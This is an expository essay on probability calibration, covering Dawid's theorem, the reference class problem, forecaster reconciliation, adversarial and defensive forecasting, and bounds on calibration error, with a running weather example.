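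The probability axioms follow from requiring calibrated forecasts to stay calibrated when the set changes. No forecast can be negative, because a set of negative forecasts would have a negative sum, while the number of events is always at least 0. Adding a certain event to a calibrated set raises the number of events by 1, so the forecast for that event must be 1.

For additivity, take two events $A$ and $B$ that cannot both happen, such as tomorrow being the wettest day of the year and being dry. Let $S$ be the sum of some other forecasts and $N$ the number of those other events that happen. If the whole set is calibrated, then

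$$S + p(A) + p(B) = N + y_A + y_B.$$

Now replace the two forecasts with a single forecast for "$A$ or $B$". Since at most one of the two happens, $y_{A \text{ or } B} = y_A + y_B$, and the right-hand side does not change. The new set is calibrated only if the left-hand side doesn't change either, which means that

$$p(A \text{ or } B) = p(A) + p(B).$$

Conditional probability comes out in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster has the same information on each of $d$ days and is calibrated over those days both on $B$ and on "$A$ and $B$". Then $B$ happens on $d\,p(B)$ days, and both happen on $d\,p(A \text{ and } B)$ days. What number should the forecaster give to $A$ on the days when $B$ occurs? To be calibrated there, it has to satisfy

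$$d\,p(B) \cdot p(A \mid B) = d\,p(A \text{ and } B), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(A \text{ and } B)}{p(B)}.$$

In the weather record, let $B$ be low pressure in the evening and $A$ rain the next day. A forecaster who knows nothing about either would give $B$ a probability of 0.5 and "$A$ and $B$" a probability of 0.35, since 350 of the 1,000 days had both. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.7, the same probability of rain that the pressure forecaster gives after a low-pressure evening. This argument requires the forecaster to have the same information every day. If the information varies, the days on which $B$ happens may be unrepresentative, and the ratio is no longer guaranteed to be calibrated on them.

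Van Fraassen's theorem is an argument against incoherent opinions because it shows that no possible set of cases would fit them. Höltgen's derivations are more practical, since they give rules for turning forecasts calibrated on some sets into forecasts calibrated on related sets. He offers the derivations as a reason to obey the probability axioms, but leaves open whether every forecaster must.

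### Objections to frequentism

Finite frequentism is the view that the probability of an event is identical to its frequency in a finite set of actual cases. Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, gives fifteen arguments against it. Some concern the few values a frequency can take in a small set. Heads on a single coin toss, like rain tomorrow, can only have a frequency of 0 or 1, and heads can't have a probability of one half in three tosses. Another problem is that frequencies depend partly on luck. A fair coin may well land heads on seven of ten tosses, but a finite frequentist has to say that its probability of heads was 0.7 in those tosses.

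Some frequentists appeal instead to the frequency that an imaginary infinite sequence would have. Hájek argues against this in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*. Others reply that finite frequencies are a good enough approximation. The philosopher Steeger reports a rough consensus that this reply does not save frequentism as an analysis of what probabilities are.

For van Fraassen, a probability expresses an opinion, and for Höltgen, it is the output of a method of prediction. Both use frequencies to judge probabilities but not to define them, so a 70% forecast for a single day makes sense on either account.

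The objection from luck still has some force against reading forecasts as finite frequencies. A forecaster who says 0.5 for each of ten tosses of a fair coin is miscalibrated on those ten if seven land heads, and nobody without a way of predicting the tosses could have done better. So good forecasting can't require exact calibration on a small set. Höltgen responds by bounding how often large samples are misleading.

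A weather simulation may use such fine measurements that no input ever occurs twice, and it may never issue the same forecast twice, so there are no repeated trials to count. Höltgen's sum still works, because one can add up a thousand different forecasts and compare the total with the number of rainy days. He takes this as evidence that good forecasting involves more than looking up stable frequencies, since otherwise a table of past cases could replace the simulation.

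A forecaster can match the total number of events over all cases while being wrong in every case. A useful test requires someone to choose smaller sets, such as all coastal days with a forecast between 0.65 and 0.75.

### The reference class problem

That choice is the reference class problem again. People who think an event has one true probability have to say which class determines it, and even people who only need a number have to pick a class to work with. Classes often overlap without one containing the other, so the obvious advice, to use the narrowest class with enough data, doesn't always identify a single class.

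Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics examination. His risk of failing could be estimated from his failure rate across all his other examinations, or from the failure rate of the other students in statistics. Neither class contains the other. The first rate leaves out how hard the statistics examination is, and the second leaves out how able Karl is. Mathematical methods can combine the two, but Dawid describes them as advanced and far from easy to apply.

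Dawid shows that even if Karl could retake statistics as often as he liked, his own failure rate over many attempts could be a misleading guide to his risk on the first. Suppose that each failure damages Karl's confidence and each pass restores it. An urn can model this, starting with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After every draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Over many draws the share of green settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending mostly on luck in the early draws. Karl's risk on his first attempt is surely one half, whatever his failure rate on later attempts.

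Hájek himself responded, in his 2007 paper, by treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view there may be no such thing as the probability that John Smith will live to 61, only his probability given that he is, say, a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Höltgen replies that this doesn't settle the probability, because two mortality tables may give different figures for consumptive Englishmen of that age. He denies that this is a problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, and he thinks people should use one that seems likely to be calibrated on the sets they care about.

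An insurance company can take that advice because it cares about the total number of claims, but John Smith cares about a single case. Höltgen accepts that someone who makes only a few grave decisions can't expect calibration, and he suggests more caution in such cases. He also argues that a good record on many past cases gives some reason, though perhaps a small one, to rely on the next forecast.

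### An 87% risk of cancer

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. She had decided to have both breasts removed. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a genetics company, Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure was therefore an upper limit on a frequency in a group. Jolie treated it as her own risk, though she added that the risk differs for each woman.

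Dawid considers what would justify Jolie in taking the group figure as her own risk. On a frequency view, the facts used to form the group would have to include everything relevant to her risk. On a view of probability as belief, the person making the judgement would have to regard Jolie and the other carriers as *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them around would make no difference to that person's opinions. This condition is weaker because it allows for differences between the women that the person doesn't know about. It fails as soon as the person learns something about Jolie in particular, such as her family history. Dawid thinks neither condition is fully realistic, but he has no doubt that the group figure is useful.

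Dawid sees little evidence that, as we added more and more facts about a person, the frequency would settle down to a value we could call her real risk. Even the probability that a tossed coin lands heads might go to 0 or 1 given enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table.

Dawid therefore starts instead with forecasts for individuals and tests them against groups. His example is a prisoner, Cain, who is up for parole. An assessor should consider everything she knows about Cain and people like him, and state the odds at which she would bet that Cain will commit a violent act. Others can check her forecasts only across many prisoners, in suitably chosen groups. If the forecasts pass these checks, Dawid would place "some limited confidence" in her figure for Cain. He also sees a case for deliberately using fewer facts, because forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are easier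 to get right on average, though they fit the individual less closely.

### When two forecasters disagree

Two assessors might both pass such tests and still assign Cain very different probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that assessors who agree on the data need not continue to disagree so widely. Their procedure uses the assessors' disagreement to choose the reference class.

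We say that two forecasters disagree about a case if their forecasts differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose they disagree about a share $\alpha$ of the population. If we split these cases by which forecaster gives the higher number, one of the two groups contains at least $\alpha/2$ of the population. The forecasters' average forecasts for that group differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the actual frequency must be at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from one of them. Comparing that average with the frequency can prove that the forecaster is wrong about the group.

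The remedy is to shift all of that forecaster's numbers in the group by the same amount $\Delta$, so that their average matches the frequency. This lowers the forecaster's average squared error, $E[(f(X) - Y)^2]$, by the group's share of the population times $\Delta^2$. The largest available correction always gains at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

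Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must come to an end, and they end only when the forecasters disagree about less than a share $\alpha$ of the cases. (In the full version, which rounds the corrections, the guaranteed gain is half as large.)

The pressure and place forecasters can serve as an example, with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Kind of day | Rain frequency | Pressure forecaster | Place forecaster, before | Place forecaster, after |
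|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, low pressure | 80% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coast, high pressure | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Inland, low pressure | 60% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Inland, high pressure | 20% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The place forecaster and the pressure forecaster disagree about coastal days with high pressure and inland days with low pressure. In both groups the place forecaster is off by 0.2 and the pressure forecaster by 0.1, so the procedure corrects the place forecaster once in each group. Each correction lowers its squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, and the two together lower it from 0.24 to 0.22. The two forecasters now differ by 0.1 everywhere and the procedure stops.

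Both forecasts still differ from the frequencies. They are too low for coastal days with low pressure and too high for inland days with high pressure. The place forecaster is no longer even calibrated, since it now gives a probability of 0.6 on all low-pressure days, and rain fell on 70% of them. Roth and colleagues state explicitly that they guarantee agreement but not truth. They point out that no data on rain could distinguish a world in which every day has a one-half probability of rain from a world in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began.

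The agreement also holds only between these two forecasters. The full forecaster will disagree with the corrected place forecaster about coastal days with low pressure, and the record will support the full forecaster. Roth and colleagues show that a single sample of moderate size can settle a very large number of such disagreements.

The procedure needs data that neither forecaster has used before. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of cases required grows like $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$, however complicated the forecasters are. Estimating one frequency to within $\varepsilon$ in a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population takes about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ cases, so reconciliation needs about $1/\alpha^2$ times as many, or a hundred times as many when $\alpha = 0.1$.

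Forecasters who nearly agree on probabilities may still disagree about what to do. If the threshold for taking an umbrella is 0.25, forecasts of 0.24 and 0.26 lead to opposite choices. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the forecasters agree on the best action.

Roth and colleagues call someone in the small remaining group Kasey, and suppose that the forecasters agree about 99% of people but not about him. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They argue that because there are few people like Kasey, an institution can send these cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours the person. That is a sensible policy for the institution, but Kasey still has two conflicting forecasts.

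### Are there true probabilities?

People disagree about whether one of Kasey's numbers could be the true one. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, treats true probabilities, if there are any, as the rules by which nature produces the data. For example, a coin with the same face on both sides will always or never land heads, whatever anyone believes. Kim proves, under some basic assumptions, that a machine can learn true probabilities if and only if it can observe them directly, which roughly means calculating them as frequencies in a true population. The cases must all follow the same distribution, but they need not be independent.

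Höltgen holds that every probability depends on a model, including those in a casino. A gambler who gives each face of a 20-sided die a probability of 1/20 has assumed that the die is symmetrical and ignored how it is thrown. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual odds, and they used it successfully in casinos. The usual odds seem objective only because most gamblers have no better information. Quantum physics may involve genuine chance, but Höltgen points out that nobody could work out the resulting probability for an ordinary coin toss.

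Dawid agrees about people, and says there are "no such things" as objective individual risks. Roth and colleagues take no position on this, since their procedure works just as well if every true probability is 0 or 1.

The dispute affects what Jolie could have meant by asking whether 87% was correct, but not how anyone tests a set of forecasts. If true probabilities exist, the figure could be right for carriers of the gene as a group and wrong for her. For Höltgen, she was right to call it her risk, provided she understood that another model might give her a different one. If Kim's result is right, even someone who believes in true probabilities could not have told her what hers was, because there was no group of people identical to her in which to count cases.

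## Reading forecasts as frequencies in a long sequence

A weather forecaster who issues a probability of rain every evening builds up a record, even though no two days have exactly the same weather. Dawid's 1982 paper studies this kind of forecasting with feedback. The forecaster works one day at a time instead of setting the whole year's probabilities in advance, and each forecast can use everything she has learned so far, including whether it rained on each earlier day.

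Let $f_i$ be her forecast for day $i$, made the evening before, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it doesn't. Dawid assumes that she is coherent in a demanding sense, which means that she assigns probabilities to all possible courses of events at the start, and each $f_i$ is her probability of rain on day $i$ given what has happened by the time she makes the forecast.

### Dawid's theorem

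An examiner now chooses a test set of days. It could be all the days with a forecast close to 0.7, every second day, or every Tuesday that follows two rainy days. The only restriction is that the examiner must decide by the evening before whether a day counts. Once $n$ test days have passed, he compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{test days}} f_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{test days}} Y_i .$$

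Dawid proved that if the test set contains infinitely many days, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the difference between her average forecast and the event's frequency shrinking to zero. For days with forecasts close to 0.7, she is therefore certain of being calibrated at 0.7. She is also certain of being conditionally calibrated if the examiner sorts those days further by information that the forecaster has by the evening before.

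The proof uses her daily errors, $Y_i - f_i$. If she says 0.7, then under her own probabilities the error will be 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, which averages to zero. The examiner's choice of days can't change this average, because he uses only information that her forecast already takes into account. Her total error over the test days is therefore a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The errors on different days are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of $n$ errors has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.005 for 10,000 test days.

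This shows that she expects close agreement on any long record. To prove that the difference shrinks to zero and stays there, Dawid divides the error on the $n$th test day by $n$ before adding the errors up. The variance of this new total never exceeds

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24},$$

so the total settles down to a finite value with probability 1. A standard lemma then shows that the ordinary average of the errors goes to zero.

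As with side information, the examiner must decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. Otherwise, the examiner could select only dry days, whatever the forecasts were.

### When the record looks bad

The theorem has odd consequences for a forecaster whose record is poor. Suppose that each evening she states her median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, which is the temperature she thinks the maximum is equally likely to exceed or not to exceed. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded her median 80 times. Each evening, given everything that had happened so far, she assigned a probability of one half to the maximum exceeding her median. Under her own probabilities, the 100 results are therefore like independent tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of 80 or more heads is less than one in a billion.

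Most people would conclude that her medians are too low, but she can't coherently agree. She already knew about the 80 days when she chose tomorrow's median, and if she had thought they justified a higher one, she would have chosen it. So she must still give probability one half to tomorrow's outcome exceeding her median, and attribute her record to chance.

This depends on when the feedback arrives. Someone might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the Soviet Union, and get no answers until later. She can coherently suspect that her estimates share a bias, because she made them all. If most of the answers turn out to be above her medians, she can raise her remaining estimates.

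Recalibration has the same problem. Suppose that it rained on only 20% of the days to which the weather forecaster gave 30%, so she decides to say 20% the next time she feels like saying 30%. She already knew the record when she arrived at 30%, so she would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same information. The change would be fine if she had formed the 30% opinion before she saw the record. Dawid concludes that anyone who recalibrates their own sequential forecasts is incoherent. The objection doesn't apply to listeners who adjust her forecasts, or to engineers who recalibrate a learned model.

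A coherent forecaster learns from every outcome, but she can't learn from her own mistakes unless her initial opinions allow it. One of Dawid's examples helps to explain why. A forecaster believes that it rains each day with some fixed but unknown probability, independently of the other days, and at the start she considers every value of that probability equally likely. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, her forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose that wet and dry days simply alternate, starting with a wet one. After 11 days she has seen 6 wet ones, so she says 7/13, or about 0.54, and day 12 is dry. Her forecasts approach one half, and she is calibrated overall. But on the days that follow a rainy day, she always says slightly more than one half and it never rains. She will never notice the pattern, because her initial opinions gave probability zero to weather that alternates for ever.

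### The paradox and some replies

Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Poor calibration is common, and people know it. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, but these happened 15% of the time. The pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and these happened 12% of the time. No sensible forecaster would rule out being as poorly calibrated as these pundits, yet coherence requires her to give that possibility probability zero.

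A coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated. Dawid thinks that this possibility, unlike a dart hitting one exactly specified point on a board, should not be ignored just because its probability is zero. Under his preferred version of Cromwell's rule, an event that nobody can safely ignore should have a positive probability. Coherence breaks this rule, and Dawid wrote that his confidence in the "universal applicability" of coherence was shaken. He recommends that a forecaster treat her own probabilities as doctors treat a diagnostic computer program, which they use as long as it seems to work. If her record becomes bad enough, she should revise her opinions, even though doing so is incoherent. He admits that this doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

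The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but was not troubled by it. To have the initial opinions that Dawid assumes, the forecaster would have to list everything she might ever learn, including meteorological theories nobody has thought of yet, and decide in advance how she would respond to each. She would also need a perfect memory. Nobody can do this. So it seems that a person who changes her mind after a bad record is often working out an opinion for the first time, and has no earlier opinion to contradict. Kadane adds that a finite record can't contradict a claim about a limit. That is true, but a finite record can still be very improbable, as with the 80 days out of 100, which had a probability of less than one in a billion.

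Others took the theorem as a reason to care less about calibration. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued that long-run calibration gives no ground for preferring one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster is sure of achieving it. *The calibration question* proposes that a forecaster may well blame bad luck for a poor record, but should weigh that explanation against the possibility that she doesn't know enough.

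Seidenfeld's argument applies before any weather has been observed. Once there is a record, the forecasters' shared certainty becomes a way to test them. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) combines the view of probability as personal belief with Karl Popper's idea that science advances by refuting theories. A forecaster may be certain that her forecasts will match the frequencies, but the people who rely on her don't have to be. Because she was certain, a clear mismatch in the record discredits her probabilities.

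### Probabilities defined by calibration

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, bases a definition of probability on a forecaster passing every such test. The tests must be limited, because in hindsight there is always a set of days on which it never rained. Dawid therefore admits only test sets that a computer program could pick out in advance from the available information, which he calls the information base. There are infinitely many such programs, but they can all go on one numbered list. A coherent forecaster, who gives probability 1 to passing each test, therefore also gives probability 1 to passing all of them together.

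Two forecasters who use the same information and pass all these tests must end up agreeing. If Ann's forecast were more than 0.1 above Bob's on infinitely many days, the examiner, who sees both forecasts the evening before, could test them on just those days, and at least one of them would fail. Roth and colleagues can reconcile two forecasters on a finite set of data for the same reason.

Dawid proposes regarding the values on which successful forecasters agree as the objective probabilities for that sequence. These probabilities don't require repeated trials under identical conditions, but they depend on the information base. His later paper illustrates this with a questionnaire that sorts offenders into nine categories of risk. If the category is all that anyone knows, a forecaster passes only by assigning each person the actual reoffending rate in their category.

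As in the wind example, a forecaster with more information will have different probabilities, but on the days when a less informed forecaster says 0.4, hers must average 0.4 in the long run. If the weather were completely determined in advance, a forecaster with full information would always say 0 or 1, and 40% of her forecasts on those days would be 1. Someone who believes the weather is determined can therefore still sensibly forecast 0.4.

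These objective probabilities are still of little help with a single case. Changing a finite number of forecasts never affects a limit, so the theory doesn't determine the probability of rain tomorrow. The limits also depend on the order of the cases, unlike frequencies in a finite set. If a sequence contains infinitely many wet and dry days, we could rearrange it to have two wet days for each dry one, and the limiting frequency of rain would be two thirds, whatever it was before. Days come in a natural order, but students who resit different examinations at different times don't.

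### A rule that defeats every fixed method

A method that produces calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does would be useful. In 1982 Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could have one, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent forecaster can.

Belot (2013) gives a simple version of the argument in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*. Suppose the forecaster uses a fixed method that turns each weather history into a single probability of rain. An adversary who knows the method can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half.

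| Forecast | Weather under the adversary's rule | Error in the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | It always rains | More than 0.5 too low |
| 0.5 or above | It never rains | At least 0.5 too high |

At least one of these two kinds of day occurs infinitely often, and on those days the average forecast always differs from the frequency of rain by at least 0.5. The forecaster can't correct this by learning. If she lowers her forecasts after a long drought, it starts to rain as soon as they fall below one half.

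Oakes's adversary only needs to choose the probability of rain, not whether it rains. For example, when the forecast is 0.2, he makes the probability 0.7, so the frequency of rain on those days approaches 70%.

None of this contradicts Dawid's theorem, because a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to the weather sequences on which her forecasts would be miscalibrated. But such sequences exist for every coherent forecaster. The statistician Mark Schervish proved, also in 1985, that any given method fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable method fails. Dawid replied that these last sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because any forecaster with computable initial opinions gives the whole set of them probability zero.

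Belot's paper weakens this reply. He imagines two players who take turns adding a block of days to a sequence, the first trying to make the forecaster calibrated and the second trying to make her miscalibrated. On each of his turns, the second player follows the rule "rain exactly when the forecast is below one half" until the average error is greater than 0.25 on either the days with forecasts below one half or the remaining days. He can do this however many well-forecast days the first player has added, and he does it on every turn, so the average errors never settle down to zero. Topologists call a property of sequences typical when a player can always force it in this kind of game, so in their sense miscalibration is typical for any given forecaster. Belot concludes that a Bayesian forecaster, meaning one who is coherent and learns from data in the way Dawid assumes, has to be certain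 that she will be calibrated even though miscalibration is typical. He doubts that rationality can require this.

The argument is less damaging than it sounds, because sequences that are "typical" in this sense have surprising properties. The second player could also add a very long run of wet days on one turn and an even longer run of dry days on the next, so a typical sequence has no limiting frequency of rain. By the same standard, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no limiting frequency of heads, yet few people would stop expecting a fair coin to land heads about half the time. Belot himself notes that a pragmatic statistician has little to worry about, since calibration in the infinite long run is remote from practical questions. The result does show that a forecaster's certainty comes from her initial opinions and not from the task.

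### Why random forecasts succeed

The adversary's rule works only if he knows which side of one half the forecast will be on. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster choose her number partly at random. The adversary may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose tomorrow's weather before he sees tonight's number. Foster and Vohra proved that she can then be calibrated on every sequence, with probability as close to 1 as she likes. This probability comes only from her random choices, and she needs no assumptions about the weather.

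Suppose the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and keeps a running total of her errors for each value. On the days she said 0.4, it has rained 6 more times than her forecasts implied, and on the days she said 0.5, 3 fewer times. Tonight she chooses between them at random, saying 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. Weighted by these probabilities, the two totals cancel, because $\frac{1}{3}\times 6 = \frac{2}{3}\times 3$.

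The sum of the squares of the two totals is $6^2 + 3^2 = 45$. On average, this sum grows by about 0.7 if it rains tomorrow and about 0.6 if it stays dry, so the adversary gains almost nothing either way. If she had simply said 0.4 and it had rained, the sum would have grown by about 7.6.

She can always find two neighbouring values like these, or a value whose total is exactly zero. The total at 0 can never be negative, because the share of rainy days can't be below 0, and the total at 1 can never be positive, because that share can't be above 1. The totals must therefore change sign or reach zero somewhere from 0 to 1. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, call this approach forecast hedging and derive the main existing results on calibration from it.

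The game theorist Sergiu Hart found another proof in 1995, which doesn't construct a method, and wrote it up in *Calibrated Forecasts*. If the number of days is fixed and the forecaster can use only a limited set of values, she and the adversary are playing a finite game in which her loss is her calibration error. If the adversary had to reveal his plan in advance, including any probabilities he uses but not the results of his random choices, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each evening and round it to the nearest permitted value. With enough days, her calibration error would be small for the same reason as in Dawid's theorem, except that her probabilities would be the ones the adversary actually used.

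In fact he doesn't reveal his plan. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, neither player is worse off for revealing a randomised plan first. So if the forecaster has a good reply to each of his plans, she also has one randomised plan that is good against all of them. As Foster and Hart (2022) note in *Calibeating*, the proof shows that such a plan exists but doesn't construct it.

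### Defensive forecasting

The forecaster needs very little randomness. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes earlier work in which the forecaster computes a number every evening and only rounds it at random by a small amount. She needs no randomness if the examiner treats forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 almost alike, as a sensible examiner would.

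*Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) introduced a method in which a sceptic bets against the forecaster. A ticket pays $Y$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and its price is the forecast $p$. Each evening, before the forecaster announces $p$, the sceptic announces how many tickets $S(p)$ he would buy at each possible price, where a negative number means he would sell. His gain is $S(p)(Y - p)$. Some betting strategies make the sceptic rich if the forecasts are miscalibrated, so the forecaster's task is to keep him from making money.

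*Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (Vovk, 2004) shows that the forecaster can always choose a price at which the sceptic can't gain, whatever the weather, provided that $S(p)$ has no jumps. If $S(p) = 0$ at some price, she announces that price and no bet takes place. Otherwise $S(p)$ is either positive at every price or negative at every price. If it is positive, the sceptic buys at any price, so she announces 1 and he pays 1 for a ticket that can't pay more than 1. If it is negative, he sells at any price, so she announces 0 and he gives his tickets away.

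The rule "rain exactly when the forecast is below one half" corresponds to a sceptic who buys a ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price. The number of tickets he buys, $S(p)$, jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so no price protects the forecaster from a possible loss. If the sceptic instead gradually reduced his purchases to zero as the price rose to 0.5, the forecaster could set the price at 0.5 and the sceptic would gain nothing.

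Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, extend the method to more than two outcomes, again with no assumptions about how the data arise. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes the method's predictions as the result of "correcting past mistakes" rather than of foreseeing the future. Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, point out that the weather is probably not chosen to make forecasters fail. They therefore apply such a method on top of an existing forecaster, so that the forecasts still use what that forecaster knows and the guarantee holds even if the forecaster's assumptions fail.

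### How fast the errors shrink

The usual way to measure calibration error over $T$ days is to take the number of rainy days at each forecast value, subtract the number that the forecasts implied, and add up the sizes of these differences:

$$\sum_{v}\Big|\sum_{i:\,f_i = v}(Y_i - v)\Big|.$$

For a long time, the best guarantee was that this total need not grow faster than $T^{2/3}$. The exponent comes from a compromise over the number $m$ of forecast values. Rounding to one of $m$ values adds at most about $T/m$ to the total. Chance adds about $\sqrt{mT}$, because each of the $m$ values appears on about $T/m$ days and so contributes a random error of about $\sqrt{T/m}$. The two amounts are equal when $m = T^{1/3}$, and each is then $T^{2/3}$.

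Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, were the first to improve on this exponent, after more than two decades. They use the fact that a forecaster can cancel earlier errors. If it has rained too often on days when she forecast 0.6, she can forecast 0.6 again on a day when the chance of rain is lower. They turned the problem into a board game, building on one from *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020). One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other puts a plus there for too much rain or a minus for too little. The second player may also erase pluses to the right of the cell and minuses to its left, which represent errors the forecaster could cancel. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee.

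Dagan and colleagues didn't say how far below 2/3 the exponent is. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit figure in October 2026, about 0.66294. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide an efficient method. A few months earlier, Zhang (2026) had given an efficient method in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, also without specifying how far below 2/3 its exponent is. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than $T^{0.54389}$, so the best possible exponent is between 0.544 and 0.663.

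This measure of error is flawed because tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly increase it. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error of zero. If she varies her forecast very slightly so that she never repeats a number, each day becomes its own group and the error jumps to about $T/2$. *Smooth calibration error* avoids this problem by grouping nearby forecasts. Earlier work had shown that a forecaster can keep this error down to about $\sqrt{T}$, and in November 2026 Ji and Gu proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that no forecaster can do better in general.

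A fair coin is not a strong enough adversary, because a forecaster can keep the smooth error far below $\sqrt{T}$ against it by adjusting her forecasts slightly to make up for past errors. Ji and Gu's adversary makes this harder by raising the chance of rain whenever it has rained more than she forecast and lowering it whenever it has rained less.

| Measure | Best guarantee | Limit on any guarantee | Both figures for a million days, ignoring constants |
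|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration error | $T^{0.66294}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ | 9,500 and 1,800 |
| Smooth calibration error | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 and 1,000 |

Even the largest of these figures is less than 1% of the days.

### A good record without knowledge of the weather

These forecasters know no meteorology and look only at their own past forecasts and whether it rained. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that calibration can't distinguish such a person from someone who knows the true probabilities. So good calibration alone is not evidence that a forecaster understands her subject.

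Adding more test sets doesn't solve the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (*Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, 2003) show that for any numbered list of such tests, even an infinite one, there is a forecasting scheme that passes them all, whatever the weather. The list can include every such test that a computer program could carry out. Another theorem of Sandroni's extends beyond calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows the test but not the weather can pass it with the same high probability on every sequence. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because she can prepare for a random mixture of tests, which is itself a test of this kind.

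No examiner could carry out uncountably many tests, but a forecaster could pass that many only if her forecasts also came to agree with the true probabilities of future weather. Foster and Vohra call this agreement "merging" and contrast it with calibration, which guarantees only that the forecasts will look right in hindsight.

Comparing two forecasters is more practical. Suppose the actual chance of rain on some day is $p$, an expert says $p$, and her rival says $q$. The rival's expected squared error is larger than the expert's by $(q-p)^2$. Over many days, his average error can nearly match hers only if his forecasts are close to hers. In the alternating weather, an expert who has seen the pattern has a squared error of 0, while a calibrated rival who always says 0.5 has 0.25. The comparison can't show that the better forecaster knows the true probabilities, since both may be ignorant.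 The expert must also keep her forecasts to herself until the rival has given his, because Foster and Hart show in *Calibeating* that a forecaster who sees someone else's forecasts first can match their resolution and also be calibrated.

The examiner can also sort the days by relevant side information, such as barometric pressure. A forecaster who has no information about the pressure can't be calibrated given pressure, except by luck. One who sees the barometer can be calibrated without knowing any meteorology, by running one of the methods above separately for low-pressure and high-pressure days. In weather like that of the 1,000-day record, her forecasts must then average about 0.7 at low pressure and 0.3 at high pressure. Even if she doesn't know why low pressure brings rain, people who use her forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella will, in the long run, do at least as well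 as those who rely on the pressure forecaster.

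## When a calibrated forecast should become your own probability

Someone who carries an umbrella whenever calibrated forecasts favour it can do well over the years without believing any of them. Whether she should believe them is a separate question. If the forecast for tomorrow is 0.7, should a listener make 0.7 her own degree of belief that it will rain? She does this for every possible forecast $p$ if her subjective probabilities, here written Cr (for "credence"), satisfy the *deference condition*:

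$$\mathrm{Cr}(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p.$$

The formula describes a listener's opinion. It looks like the definition of calibration, which is about how often it rains. A listener can defer to a forecaster with a terrible record or refuse to defer to one with an excellent record.

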